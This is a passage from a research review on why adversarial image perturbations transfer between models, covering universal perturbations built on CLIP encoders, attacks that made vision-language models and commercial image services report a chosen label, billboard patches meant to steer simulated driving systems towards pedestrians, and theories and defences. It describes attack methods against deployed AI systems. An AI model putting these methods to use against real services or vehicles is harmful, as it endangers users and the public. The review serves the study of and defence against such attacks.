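Many recent systems start from a pretrained image encoder such as CLIP, which OpenAI trained to match images from the web with their captions. A vision-language model, which answers questions about images, typically connects such an encoder to a language model. An attack on the encoder may therefore also work against any system built on it.

Huang, Erfani and colleagues (2025), in *X-Transfer Attacks*, built one universal perturbation from a pool of up to 64 CLIP-style encoders, with a budget of 12 out of 255, and tested it on nine others. They measured success as the relative drop in a score, so a fall in accuracy from 80% to 40% counts as 50%. Averaged over eight image collections and all nine targets, the drop was 48.4% with a single source, 69.2% with a pool of 16, 73.6% with 32 and 75.6% with 64. The gains shrink roughly as the cosine formula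 predicts, although the formula concerns a different quantity.

At each step, X-Transfer picks from the pool a few encoders that the current perturbation has so far failed to fool. In Huang and colleagues' own comparison, this selection contributed far less than having a varied pool, although they credit it with much of the method's success. With the pool of 16, picking encoders at random produced a drop of 66.9% and achieved about nine tenths of the full method's improvement over a single source.

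The same perturbation also lowered the scores of four vision-language models. With the largest pool, the caption quality score on a standard photo collection fell by 64.1% for BLIP2, 53.3% for OpenFlamingo, 29.6% for LLaVA and 28.6% for MiniGPT-4. The effect varied by task, and MiniGPT-4's score on VizWiz, a set of questions about photographs, fell by only 4.0%. Other attacks on vision-language models have failed to transfer at all, as a later section describes.

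Huang and colleagues excluded the nine target encoders from the pool of source encoders, along with any encoders that were fine-tuned to build the four vision-language models. The sources and targets are still far from independent, because all of them were trained to match web images with captions, and some were trained on the same collection. For example, one target and one of the encoders that the search chose most often were both trained on MetaCLIP data.

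The appearance of the perturbations suggests that training data affects transfer. Many look like buildings with scraps of meaningless text, and those built on encoders trained on satellite and aerial images resemble such images. Architecture also affects transfer. Perturbations built on convolutional encoders did poorly against transformers, while those built on transformers also worked on convolutional encoders.

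### One CLIP model against commercial services

Xu, Dai and colleagues (2025) present UnivIntruder in *One Surrogate to Fool Them All*. The method uses one public CLIP model as its only source to build a universal perturbation meant to make any classifier give one chosen label. They tested it on 85 models trained for four image collections.

At a budget of 32 out of 255, the average success rate was 96.5% on CIFAR-10 and 67.1% on ImageNet. That budget is large, and about a third of the perturbed images looked abnormal to ten volunteers with experience in the field. Halving the budget reduced the CIFAR-10 rate to 71.1%. On ImageNet, the success rate at the full budget was 85.1% for MobileNets and 40.8% for Swin transformers. Unperturbed ImageNet photographs received the chosen label at most 0.2% of the time, so ordinary mistakes can't explain these rates.

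The experiments also show overfitting to a single source model more clearly than any others in this group. During the search, UnivIntruder randomly rotates, shifts, rescales and partly covers the perturbed images, so that the perturbation can't depend on exact pixel positions. When Xu and colleagues left out these changes, the success rate on ImageNet ResNets fell from 77.6% to 2.4%. Varying the image evidently has some of the same benefit as varying the source model.

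The tests on public services used a reduced budget of 16 out of 255, "hen" as the label and 100 perturbed ImageNet photographs submitted by hand. The reported success rates were 53% for Google's image search, 84% for Baidu's, and 68% and 79% for the shopping sites Taobao and JD. These figures include results that only resembled a hen or belonged to a similar category. Exact matches made up more than 40% on each service.

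They also asked three vision-language models from 2023 and 2024 to say concisely what each image contained.

| Answer | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | GPT-4 | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hen only | 52% | 34% | 16% |
| Hen and the real subject | 28% | 30% | 38% |
| Both, with the hen described as an overlay | 0% | 10% | 24% |
| Something else | 4% | 6% | 4% |
| The real subject only | 16% | 20% | 18% |

Xu and colleagues count the first two rows as successes, which gives success rates of 80%, 64% and 54%. Counting the second row is debatable. If the perturbation contains a faint but recognizable trace of a hen, a model that mentions both subjects hasn't made much of a mistake, and one that mentions an overlay has described the image correctly. If only the first row counts, GPT-4o failed on 16% of the images.

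These rates are still high for a perturbation built without access to any of the services. Four other transfer attacks with the same budget averaged between 7% and 13% on the same services. The companies don't disclose their encoders or training data, so outsiders can't tell how similar the targets were to CLIP. Xu and colleagues suspect that Baidu's rate is high because its design is close to CLIP's.

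### Architecture, pretraining and data as predictors

Most transfer tests compare whatever models are available, and those usually differ in several ways at once. To separate the effects of these differences on transfer, Mamede, Neto and Sequeira (2026), in *What Makes Adversarial Examples Transfer Across Deepfake Detectors?*, trained 60 detectors that classify an image of a face as real or manipulated. They trained one for each combination of six network designs, two kinds of pretraining (on ImageNet or on face recognition) and five training sets with different kinds of manipulation.

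They then perturbed 2,000 manipulated images against each detector, with a budget of 8 out of 255, and tested them on the other 59. An attack succeeded if a detector that had recognized the image as fake now accepted it as real. They used AutoAttack (a standard combination of several searches) and a version of the Carlini-Wagner attack that averages over small random rotations, shifts and noise.

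The table shows how many percentage points the success rate rose when source and target shared one property, with the other relevant properties held fixed.

| Shared property | AutoAttack | Carlini-Wagner with random changes |
|---|---|---|
| Exact network design | 22.3 | 13.5 |
| Pretraining | 9.4 | 21.3 |
| Training data | 3.2 | 19.0 |
| Broad family (convolutional or transformer) | 3.7 | 7.1 |

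All eight effects are statistically significant, but their ranking depends on the attack. For AutoAttack, a shared network design matters most and shared training data hardly matters. For the attack with random changes, pretraining and training data matter more than design. A plausible explanation is that the random changes remove the parts of a perturbation that depend on a network's exact processing and leave the parts that exploit patterns learned from the data. This is untested, because Mamede and colleagues didn't measure gradients or internal features. They also trained each detector only once, so they couldn't measure how much the results vary between training runs.

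*Quantifying the Risk of Transferred Black Box Attacks* (Cox and Bunzel, 2025) proposes choosing source models for transfer attacks by centred kernel alignment, a score from 0 to 1 for how similarly two networks respond to the same inputs. It recommends testing a system with both similar and dissimilar sources, but reports no new experiments. A single score ranks the sources in the same order for every attack, whereas the deepfake results suggest that the best source may differ between attacks.

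The success rate averaged over all other detectors as sources was low, at 7.2% for AutoAttack and 19.5% for the other attack. Mamede and colleagues also measured how often at least one source would have worked on a given image. This rate was 96.4% with every other detector and both attacks available, and still 64.5% when they excluded sources that had the target's network design or had seen all its manipulated training images.

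That last figure is an upper bound, since a real attacker wouldn't know which source to use for which image. It allows 60 to 80 attempts per image, and some successes probably involve images that were already close to the detector's threshold. The stricter rule also still includes sources that share the target's pretraining, which was the strongest predictor for the more transferable attack. Different detectors evidently share many weaknesses, but each source exposes only some of them, so a low rate from one source is weak evidence that the target is robust.

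### Driving models with related encoders

*Understanding Adversarial Transferability in Vision-Language Models for Autonomous Driving* (Fernandez, MohajerAnsari and colleagues, 2025) tested the driving systems Dolphins, OmniDrive and LeapVAD in a simulator. The attack was a printed pattern on a bus shelter or billboard, meant to make the system recommend accelerating towards a pedestrian or turning towards a barrier. Such a patch has no norm budget because it can look like anything within its frame.

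At the crosswalk, patches succeeded in 71.7% to 84.4% of frames on the system they were built for and in 58.3% to 72.1% on the other two systems. Fernandez and colleagues define the transfer rate as the success rate on the target divided by that on the source, and report values from 0.73 to 0.92 across both scenarios. They conclude that related vision encoders are the main cause of transfer, because Dolphins and LeapVAD, which they describe as CLIP-based, form a cluster apart from OmniDrive.

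The results don't support a cluster containing LeapVAD and Dolphins. At the crosswalk, LeapVAD's patch succeeded in 71.7% of frames on LeapVAD and 72.1% on OmniDrive. The paper's formula gives a transfer rate of 1.01, but the paper reports 0.85, which comes from dividing by the success rate of OmniDrive's own patch on OmniDrive. The highway figures contain the same error. With the correct values, LeapVAD's patch transfers better to OmniDrive than to Dolphins.

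If a patch works equally well on a system it wasn't built for, the search that produced it may not have mattered. Fernandez and colleagues recorded each system's behaviour without a patch, but they don't report results for a random patch of the same size and contrast. A bright, unfamiliar billboard might be enough to disturb all three systems. The experiment shows that the three driving models react badly to the same patterns, at least in simulation, but it doesn't show that they share a weakness specific to optimized patterns.

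It also shows how hard it is to find independent models. A manufacturer might install three systems with different language models and different ways of combining vision and text, and expect them to fail separately. If their encoders learned from similar web data, the systems could still make the same mistakes. The deepfake study is better evidence for this concern, because there the researchers varied pretraining separately from everything else. (Adversarially trained source models can also change transfer, for reasons that belong with the retraining experiments.)

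### Tests on people

Human vision is about as separate from an image classifier as a target can be, because the two differ in architecture and training and share no weights. In *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*, Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018) built perturbations that transferred strongly between computer vision models, and adapted those models to match the first stages of human visual processing. The perturbed images influenced how people classified them when they had only a short time to look.

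Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues (2023), in *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception*, also found that subtle perturbations affect people. Neither result means that people are fooled in the same way as networks. A typical attack makes a network confidently wrong on most images, whereas a perturbation can reliably shift a group of people's choices while changing few individual answers. Veerabadran and colleagues note that a person might well dismiss the perturbation as a flaw in the picture.

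Other experiments test whether people perceive adversarial images as networks do. *Humans can decipher adversarial images* reports that people reliably anticipated the labels that networks give to these images, including ones that resemble television static. This is a weaker claim than transfer, because a person can work out that a network would call a patch of static a particular object without being inclined to see that object.

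*What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?* disputes even the weaker claim. Its experiments varied the choice of images, the answers people could pick from, the method of generating the images and the network's training data. When these factors were controlled, agreement between people and networks fell to near chance. Much of the earlier agreement seems to have come from people making educated guesses by matching a superficial feature, such as colour, to one of a few possible answers. People seldom agreed with the machine label even on images that several networks confidently labelled the same way, so a weakness can recur across separately trained networks and still be largely absent from human vision.

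## Experiments that change the data or the internal representation

Transfer tests compare trained models, so they measure how often models share errors but don't show why. To look for a cause, researchers have changed the training images or the number of internal values a network uses to store its features, then checked whether perturbations still transfer.

### Fragile patterns in the data

In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) propose that ordinary images contain patterns that predict the label well but can be reversed by a tiny change. Any accurate classifier is likely to learn such patterns, and two classifiers that learn the same ones will share errors.

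The definitions cover two classes, labeled y = ±1. A feature is any function f that maps an image to a number, normalized to mean 0 and variance 1.

- A feature is **useful** if it correlates with the label, so that the average of y·f(x) is at least some positive number ρ.
- It is **robustly useful** if the average is still positive after an attacker has changed every image, within the budget, to make y·f(x) as low as possible.
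- It is **non-robust** if it is useful but the attacker can make the average negative.

Suppose one measurement of an image averages +10 in one class and −10 in the other, with an overall standard deviation of 20. A second averages +0.1 and −0.1, with an overall standard deviation of 0.125. Dividing by the standard deviation gives the first a usefulness of 0.5 and the second 0.8. An attacker who can shift either measurement by 1 lowers the first's usefulness to 0.45 and the second's to −7.2. If the noise follows a bell curve, a classifier that uses only the first measurement is right about 72% of the time, and one that uses only the second is right about 91% of the time. Training for accuracy alone therefore favours the second, more fragile measurement.

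Ilyas and colleagues prove a related result for two classes of normally distributed data. For a given total variance, an attack increases the loss least when the data vary equally in every direction. A model is vulnerable to attack in directions where the data vary very little, because a small change there is large compared with the natural variation.

"Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features" tested whether the fragility comes from the data by rebuilding the CIFAR-10 training images. For each image, the procedure started from an unrelated one and altered it until the last internal layer of an adversarially trained network responded as it did to the original. The rebuilt images should contain mainly the features that the robust network relies on. A new network trained on them in the ordinary way classified 85.4% of ordinary test images correctly, and 48.2% under attacks with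 an l2 length of 0.25. Training on the original images gave 95.3% and 4.5%. Rebuilding the images with an ordinary network instead gave an accuracy under attack of only 0.8%.

The training method was the same in all three cases, so the images caused the difference. But the robustness was only partial. At a perturbation length of 0.5, accuracy fell to 21.9%, compared with 70.9% for the network trained directly against attacks.

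### Learning from mislabelled images

The experiment most often cited from this paper removes the visible evidence for the right answer and leaves only the perturbations:

1. Train an ordinary network.
2. Give each training image a target class, either at random or by moving one place along the list of classes.
3. Perturb the image until the network assigns it to the target class. On CIFAR-10 the l2 budget was 0.5, or about 0.009 per pixel value on a scale from 0 to 1.
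4. Relabel the image with the target class.
5. Train a new network on the relabelled images alone, and test it on ordinary images with their true labels.

To a person, the new training set looks like the old one with wrong labels. The table gives the new network's accuracy on ordinary test images.

| Training images | CIFAR-10 | Restricted ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Original images and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
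| Perturbed, random target class | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Perturbed, next class in the list | 43.7% | 64.4% |

Guessing on CIFAR-10 would give 10%. If the perturbations exploited only accidents of the first network, they could not have taught a second network to recognize real cats and ships. They must contain patterns that also occur in ordinary images of the target class. (Restricted ImageNet sorts photographs into nine groups, and dogs account for 118 of the 203 original classes. Unless the test set was balanced, always answering "dog" would score about 58%, so the CIFAR-10 figures are easier to interpret.)

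In *Robust Feature Leakage*, Goh (2019) measured a flaw in the random labels. Suppose a robust feature is +1 for cats and −1 for dogs. Random relabelling removes its correlation with the label, but an attack that pushes the feature by 0.1 towards each new label creates a faint correlation in the right direction. A new network could learn from that correlation without using any fragile pattern. Goh trained a linear classifier on only ten robust features with the random labels and got 23.5% accuracy, which is a lower bound on the leak.

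With the shifted labels, the same classifier got 6.8%, worse than guessing. Here the robust features are associated with the wrong label, since every picture of a cat is labeled "deer". A network that learned from the visible content would therefore call cats deer in the test as well. The network trained by Ilyas and colleagues gave the true label to 43.7% of test images and the shifted label to 16.2%. That 43.7% is the lower of the two headline figures, but it is the better evidence. When they made the perturbations with a robust network instead, 65.5% of test images got the shifted label and 5.8% got the true one.

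If shared fragile patterns cause transfer, then architectures that learn these patterns easily should also be easy to fool with them. Ilyas and colleagues trained five architectures on the shifted-label images, which they had built against a ResNet-50. The better an architecture then did on the ordinary test set, the more often attacks on the ResNet-50 transferred to a normally trained network of that architecture. The relation also held for attacks meant to produce a chosen label. But a correlation across five architectures can't rule out a common cause. An architecture similar to ResNet-50 might score high on both measures for reasons that have little to do with the data.

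### Perturbations built not to transfer

Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, showed that changing the search objective produces quite different perturbations. The usual search minimizes the source network's loss on the target class. Nakkiran added the average loss of ten other networks on the true class, which favors perturbations that make the source network predict the target class while the other ten still predict the true class.

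All the networks were ResNet18s trained on CIFAR-10 from different random starts. Nakkiran measured transfer to a newly trained network outside the group of ten, then repeated the relabelling experiment with shifted labels.

| Attack | Fools the source | Transfers to a new network | Accuracy after relabelled training, true labels | Accuracy after relabelled training, shifted labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
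| Usual, l-infinity | 99.6% | 52.1% | 23.7% | 40.4% |
| Non-transferring, l-infinity | 98.6% | 0.8% | 2.5% | 75.9% |
| Usual, l2 | 99.9% | 82.5% | 33.2% | 27.3% |
| Non-transferring, l2 | 99.3% | 1.7% | 2.8% | 70.8% |

The non-transferring attacks fooled the source network almost every time, under the same budgets. Nearly every image therefore has some small adversarial perturbations that transfer to a separately trained network and others that don't. An ordinary gradient search tends to find the ones that transfer, and Nakkiran needed ten extra networks to avoid them. The usual attack's high transfer rate therefore reflects which perturbations the search tends to find, and can't be used to estimate how many errors are specific to one network.

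The results for the usual attacks also weaken one of the original claims. Ilyas and colleagues had argued that networks can rely more on fragile patterns than on robust ones, because their network's predictions matched the true labels more often than the shifted ones. In Nakkiran's l-infinity test, the predictions matched the shifted labels 40.4% of the time and the true labels 23.7%. Nakkiran used larger budgets, ten attack steps instead of 100, and a smaller network, and any of these might explain the difference.

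Nakkiran also built a task whose data contain no fragile pattern. Each image is all black or all white, with slight pixel noise, and 10% of the labels are wrong. On a pixel scale from −1 to 1, a simple classifier can withstand any change of up to 0.9 per pixel. A ResNet18 trained on 10,000 of these images was robust after one pass through the data. But once it had been trained to fit 99.9% of the labels, including wrong ones, a perturbation of 0.01 changed its answer on almost every test image. Fitting the wrong labels made its output change steeply between neighbouring images.

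Another objection is that the definition of a non-robust feature is too broad. For any robust feature, one can construct a function that has the same value on every image that ever occurs and the opposite value at points very close to those images. That function is useful and non-robust, so every dataset has non-robust features, and the definition alone doesn't separate fragile data from safe data. Ilyas and colleagues acknowledge that their formal definition doesn't fully match the intended idea, but they argue that their experiments establish more than the definition requires, since a network could not learn to classify ordinary images from such artificial features.

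In their reply to Nakkiran, they accept that both kinds of perturbation exist. They argue that useful fragile patterns cause some of the vulnerability, so removing the accidental errors would not remove all of it. They also point out that the new network learned almost nothing about the true classes from the non-transferring perturbations, and that this dataset falls on the trend line of their five-architecture graph. These results strengthen the feature account's explanation of transfer, although the experiment was meant to refute that account.

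### Universal perturbations in the relabelling experiment

In *On Distinctive Properties of Universal Perturbations*, Park, Wei and colleagues (2021) found that searching over many images produces less general patterns, which other networks share less, than searching over fewer images. They used ResNet-18 networks and a ten-class selection of ImageNet, and built perturbations with an l2 budget of 6 to push images towards a chosen class.

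When magnified, universal perturbations contained recognizable dog heads, birds and car outlines, while single-image perturbations looked like noise. The most effective patches of a universal perturbation also most resembled the target class. Shifting a single-image perturbation by more than eight pixels reduced its success rate to 10%, the level of chance, but universal perturbations kept some of their effect when shifted.

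Park and colleagues then repeated the relabelling experiment with random target classes. A new network reached 74.5% accuracy on ordinary images when it learned from single-image perturbations, and 23.2% when it learned from universal ones. They also tested perturbations that each had to work for a set number of images. Accuracy was between 57% and 61% with two, four or eight images, but fell to 34.3% with 16 and to about 20% with 32 or more.

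Making the images more alike hardly helped. Perturbations that had to work on only one broad class gave 23.9%, and those that had to work on only one narrow class, such as a single breed of dog, gave 27.1%.

The low accuracy might instead arise because many training images carry the same vector. A new network could learn to recognize that exact vector, which doesn't help it classify ordinary images, and miss other useful signal the vector contains. But Park and colleagues also tested transfer directly, to a second ResNet-18 and to a VGG16, by counting how often the target model gave the chosen label. Universal perturbations transferred less than single-image ones for every class. Both tests suggest that universal perturbations contain relatively little useful signal, at least for this search method and these networks.

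Errors common to many images therefore differ from errors common to many models in practice as well as in definition. A large dog-like texture can dominate one network's predictions on most photographs, while the faint patterns that several networks share may depend on the photograph.

### A pattern that only one model can use

If shared features cause transfer, making two models rely on different features should stop it. Tramèr and colleagues tested this in 2017 with a linear and a quadratic model that distinguished handwritten 3s from 7s. Both were more than 98% accurate, and more than 60% of attacks with an l2 norm of 4 transferred between them.

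The researchers then added a mark to two pixels in the centre of each digit. The two pixels have the same sign in a 7 and opposite signs in a 3. Neither pixel alone is informative, and no weighted sum of the two separates the classes, so the linear model does not use the mark. A quadratic model can multiply the pixels, and the sign of the product always identifies the digit.

After training on the marked digits, both models were still easy to fool. The usual attack worked only on the linear model, and reversing the mark worked only on the quadratic one. (The paper describes flipping the sign of the two pixels, but flipping both would leave their product unchanged.) To fool both models at once, an attacker had to combine the two changes.

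This disproves the general claim that two accurate, fragile models for the same task must share errors, even when they receive the same pixels as input. The class-mean theorem of Tramèr and colleagues gives conditions under which such models do share errors. Here they don't, because the mark gives the quadratic model a better feature to use. The mark is deliberately artificial, and Tramèr and colleagues leave open whether any natural dataset has a similar property.

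### Overlapping features

Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, argue instead that attacks exploit overlap between features inside the network. Many networks have to represent more features than they have internal dimensions, which is called superposition. A ResNet-18 for ImageNet, for example, computes 1,000 class scores from 512 internal values. At most 512 directions in that space can be perpendicular to each other, so some of the classes must overlap.

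An example with three classes and two internal values shows the mechanism. Each input gives some amount of evidence for each class, and the correct class is the one with the most evidence. In network A, each unit of evidence for a class adds that class's vector to the internal values. The vectors are (1, 0) for class 1, (0, 1) for class 2, and (0.71, −0.71) for class 3. The network scores each class by taking the dot product of the internal values and that class's vector. Network B is identical except that its vector for class 3 is (−0.71, 0.71).

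| | Class 1 | Class 2 | Class 3 | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original evidence | 0.80 | 1.00 | 0 | Class 2 |
| Scores in network A | 0.80 | 1.00 | −0.14 | Class 2 |
| Scores in network B | 0.80 | 1.00 | 0.14 | Class 2 |
| Evidence after the attack | 0.80 | 1.00 | 0.20 | Class 2 |
| Scores in network A | 0.94 | 0.86 | 0.06 | Class 1 |
| Scores in network B | 0.66 | 1.14 | 0.34 | Class 2 |

The attack adds a little evidence for class 3, but not nearly enough for class 3 to win. In network A, that evidence also raises the score for class 1 and lowers the score for class 2, so the network gives the wrong answer. In network B, the same change has the opposite effect on those two scores, which makes the right answer more secure.

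With three internal values and no overlap, the network would answer "class 1" only if class 1 were given more evidence than class 2, and that answer would be correct.

For a linear network of this kind, Stevinson and colleagues prove that the strongest attack from a source class to a target class changes the evidence for class i in proportion to

vᵢ · (v_target − v_source),

where v is the vector for each class. The result depends only on the angles and lengths of the vectors. Rotating all of them together leaves the attack unchanged, so two networks with the same arrangement, up to a rotation, have the same strongest attacks.

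### Changing only the correlations

Stevinson and colleagues tested this on small synthetic networks with more classes than internal values. They knew the right answer for every possible input, including perturbed ones, and counted an attack as successful only if it changed the network's answer without changing the right answer.

One experiment varied how often evidence for different classes appeared together. In one condition the inputs were independent. In another, classes came in pairs that tended to be active together. In a third, the classes formed a ring and neighbours tended to be active together. For each condition, networks were trained from different random starts, and attacks made on one network were tested on another, for 45 pairs of networks.

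| Correlations in the data | Similarity of arrangement, six classes in two dimensions | Transfer rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.18 | 5% |
| Pairs | 0.47 | 33% |
| Ring | 0.92 | 98% |

Classes that often appear together do the most damage if they overlap, so training tends to keep them apart. When classes appear independently, many arrangements are equally good, and each random start leads to a different one. The ring-structured data allow almost no choice of arrangement, so transfer rose even though the task and the type of network stayed the same.

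This is stronger causal evidence than the comparison of five architectures, because the researchers set the correlations themselves. It also shows that one kind of vulnerability can be idiosyncratic or systematic, since the networks trained on independent data also had weaknesses, but each network's were different.

When the networks had as many internal values as classes, 1,000 attempts found no adversarial example. This was almost guaranteed, because such a network can give every class its own perpendicular direction and compute the right answer exactly, so any attack that changes its answer also changes the right answer. The intermediate cases are more informative. With two internal values, accuracy under attack fell from 98.7% for two classes to 75.8% for four, 31.0% for six and 11.1% for eight. With five internal values and the same ratios of classes to internal values, it fell from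 92.0% to 33.5%. Networks were easier to fool when they had more classes per internal value, but at every ratio except the lowest, larger networks were more accurate under attack than smaller ones.

### Bottlenecks in image networks

Real networks have no known list of features, so Stevinson and colleagues studied the last step of vision transformers, where the class vectors are the weights of the final layer. They inserted a bottleneck of a chosen width just before that layer and trained the networks on CIFAR-10.

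An attack that changes a model's classification from truck to car also raises or lowers the scores of the other eight classes. If overlap governs the attack, the angles between the class vectors should predict these changes. Stevinson and colleagues measured the correlation between the predicted and actual changes, leaving out the source and target classes because the attack is designed to move their scores in the expected direction.

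| Width of the bottleneck | Correlation with the prediction | Accuracy on ordinary images | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.89 | 57.6% | 11.5% |
| 3 | 0.81 | 78.2% | 12.9% |
| 5 | 0.59 | 87.5% | 13.4% |
| 10 | 0.16 | 89.1% | 13.8% |

The predicted pattern is strong in the narrow bottleneck and nearly gone in the wide one. This is partly a mathematical consequence of the bottleneck's size. When ten class scores all depend on two numbers, any perturbation has to change the scores in a coordinated way, which the class vectors determine. The poor accuracy of the narrowest transformers doesn't explain the effect, because the correlation also fell from 0.80 to 0.33 as the bottleneck widened in ResNet-50 networks, which were at least 94.5% accurate at every width.

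The last column is harder to explain by superposition. At a budget of 2 out of 255, accuracy under attack was between 11% and 14% at every width, while accuracy on blurred and noisy images rose with width. Stevinson and colleagues therefore argue that the vulnerability is not just a symptom of too little capacity. But removing most of the overlap at the final layer made the networks barely more robust. Although the overlap shaped the attack, it did not determine whether the attack succeeded. Earlier layers might still contain plenty of superposition, or the attacks at greater widths might exploit something else.

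A network can crowd its features even without a bottleneck. Stronger weight decay, a standard penalty on large weights, reduced the number of dimensions a transformer effectively used from 29 to 6, and the correlation rose from 0.14 to 0.79.

Transformers trained on CIFAR-10 from different random starts also arranged their classes similarly, with "cat" close to "dog". That would help attacks transfer, but the rates of 5%, 33% and 98% come only from the synthetic networks. A transformer pretrained on millions of other images was almost perfectly accurate on CIFAR-10, and the order of its classes varied at random between runs. If the arrangement at the final layer is the main cause of transfer, attacks should transfer less between such networks. This seems easy to test.

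### Superposition in toy models and ResNet18

Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, tried to establish a causal link between superposition and adversarial vulnerability in both directions. Their toy networks compress 100 features into 20 internal dimensions and then reconstruct them. The rarer the features are, the more of them the network stores. Across 30 networks, those that stored more features per dimension were easier to disrupt, except that vulnerability dipped where features formed opposite pairs.

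They also trained toy networks against attacks and found that these networks stored fewer features per dimension. In an example pair, the average overlap between features was about half as large in the robust network. But robust networks were often harder to disrupt than their level of superposition would predict, so the amount of crowding isn't the whole explanation. How the features are arranged must matter too, as it does in networks A and B.

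For ResNet18, experiments have tested only how changing robustness affects superposition, not the reverse, because nobody has a way to set the level of superposition in a real network. Gorton and Lewis compared ImageNet networks trained against attacks of increasing size. They estimated superposition from the error of a sparse autoencoder, a second network that tries to rebuild the internal values from a small number of active features. The error was smaller in more robust ResNet18s. In the last stage of the network, a strong attack activated 2.8 times as many autoencoder features as clean images did (about 351 versus 126).

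Gorton and Lewis could think of no other reason for the smaller error, but the account by Ilyas and colleagues supplies one. If training against attacks makes a network discard fragile patterns, the network has fewer features to store, which makes an autoencoder's task easier. The drop in superposition would then be a result of robustness and might contribute little to it.

### Comparing the two explanations

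Both accounts attribute transfer to the data. On the non-robust feature account, separately trained networks learn the same fragile patterns, while on the superposition account, correlations in the data lead them to pack their features in the same way. The accounts differ on whether the fragility comes from the patterns themselves or from how a network represents them. On the superposition account, a pattern that is stable in the image can become fragile in a network where its representation overlaps with that of another feature, and the same pattern could be robust in a larger network.

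The synthetic networks are the best evidence that the data needn't contain fragile patterns. The right answer in that task depends only on the total evidence, and networks without compression gave that answer under attack. The superposition account has more trouble explaining the relabelling experiment. If an attack towards "class 1" works by adding irrelevant evidence for class 3, a new network trained on such images should learn a false rule. Gorton and Lewis suggest that attacks also contain combinations of useful features. That is plausible, since the strongest attack on network A also adds some real evidence for class 1. Relabelling attacked inputs from the toy networks and training new networks on them would show whether this explanation is enough.

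Stevinson and colleagues conclude that superposition is sufficient to create adversarial vulnerability, but say their experiments don't show that it is necessary. Nakkiran's experiment with black and white squares suggests that it isn't necessary. The task has two classes and needs only one feature, yet the network became fragile by memorizing wrong labels.

Gorton and Lewis argue that neurons can each represent a single concept when there is no superposition, so a network in which most neurons each represent a single concept might appear to have little superposition.

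Even if every neuron had exactly one job, the neurons' output directions could still overlap. Each block of the vision transformers in the bottleneck experiments has 1,536 hidden neurons that feed into 384 shared dimensions, so at most 384 of those directions could be perpendicular to each other. Interference may also be rare on ordinary inputs, where few features are active together, but an attacker could still cause it by activating many at once. To test whether interference explains adversarial examples, researchers would have to measure the overlap between output directions in an image network, reduce it at every layer, and see whether attacks become harder.

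## Experiments that retrain models against the perturbations

If a network's shared weakness is a single direction, training the network on images shifted along that direction, with their correct labels, should remove it. If the weakness covers many directions, a new search after this training should find another perturbation that works nearly as well.

### Ten fixed perturbations

Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues retrained VGG-F against universal perturbations in 2016. They computed ten perturbations and trained the network for five more passes through the training data. They left about half of the images unchanged and added one of the ten perturbations, chosen at random, to each of the others. They kept the perturbation's direction but scaled it for each image to the smallest size that changed the network's answer, because adding the same full vector to every image led to more overfitting.

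A new universal perturbation computed for the retrained network had a fooling rate of 76.2%, down from 93.7% before retraining. Repeating the procedure with ten new perturbations gave a rate of 80.0%. Further rounds did not lower the rate below 76.2%.

Repeated searches of one network find nearly perpendicular vectors, so the ten perturbations probably covered about ten directions. A calculation that assumes flat boundaries shows that removing them may help little. If a network is equally sensitive to 100 directions and training makes it ignore ten, the nearest boundary is only about 5% farther away. A random vector drawn from the other 90 directions typically changes the score as much as one of the same length drawn from all 100 did before training, because its whole length lies in directions that still affect the score.

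The training may also have been too brief. The paper gives fooling rates only for new perturbations, so the network might not have learned to resist even the ten it trained on.

### A perturbation that changes with the network

Shafahi and colleagues update the perturbation v throughout training. They choose v to maximize the average loss, and train the network weights w to keep this maximum as low as possible.

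Training alternates between two updates:

1. Add the current v to a batch of images and adjust the weights to lower the loss.
2. Move each number in v by the full budget in the direction that raises the batch's average loss, then clip v back into the budget.

Because the second step is so large, v can reverse completely within two batches, so the network has no fixed set of perturbations to memorize. The method takes twice as long as ordinary training. The usual adversarial training builds a separate perturbation for each image, and with seven steps per image it needs about four times as much computation as the universal method.

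The table gives results on CIFAR-10 with a perturbation budget of 8/255. The attacks are new universal perturbations computed for each network after training.

| Training | Accuracy on ordinary images | Accuracy under universal attack |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 95.2% | 9.2% |
| Separate perturbations, one step | 91.4% | 51.0% |
| Separate perturbations, seven steps | 87.3% | 86.1% |
| Universal | 93.5% | 91.8% |
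| Universal, low-cost version | 93.5% | 86.1% |

The low-cost version updates w and v from the same gradient computation, which adds almost nothing to the cost of ordinary training.

On ImageNet, with a perturbation budget of 10, universal training raised AlexNet's accuracy under attack from 3.9% to 42.0% but lowered its accuracy on ordinary photographs from 56.4% to 49.5%. A version that needs less computation reached only 28.3% under attack. A ResNet-101 improved from 7.2% to 74.4%.

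These results suggest that the VGG-F experiment failed because it used fixed perturbations or trained the network too briefly. A network can learn to resist nearly all universal perturbations at once, even though they may cover many directions.

A network trained against universal perturbations does not necessarily resist perturbations built for single images. A 20-step per-image attack reduced the accuracy of the universally trained CIFAR-10 network to 17.2%. Another version, trained using the Adam optimizer to update the perturbation v, kept 91.6% accuracy under universal attack but fell to 2.6% under the per-image attack. Universal training can therefore remove most of the weakness that images share while leaving many weaknesses that differ from image to image. A network that resists all per-image perturbations of a given size must also resist universal ones of that size, because an attacker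 could choose the same perturbation for every image.

### How far training moves the boundary

Adversarial training might also protect a network from direct attack without moving its decision boundary much. Tramèr and colleagues tested this by repeating their MNIST boundary measurements with an adversarially trained target. The average gap between the two networks' boundaries rose from 0.32 to 0.63.

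Adding that to the 1.64 needed to reach the source's boundary gives about 2.27, still well below the attacks' length of 5. Tramèr and colleagues conclude that defences of this kind leave the boundary roughly where it was and mainly make the gradients less useful to a direct attacker. An attacker can get around this by following another network's gradients.

Early adversarial training commonly used one-step attacks, and Shafahi and colleagues note that networks trained this way can withstand those attacks but still be vulnerable to many-step ones. Later training used many-step attacks and was much better at stopping transfer from ordinary networks. In *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses*, a plain many-step attack on an ordinary ResNet-50, with a budget of 4/255, fooled an adversarially trained ResNet-50 on only 0.4% of images. The best of six attacks designed to transfer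 fooled it on 2.2%.

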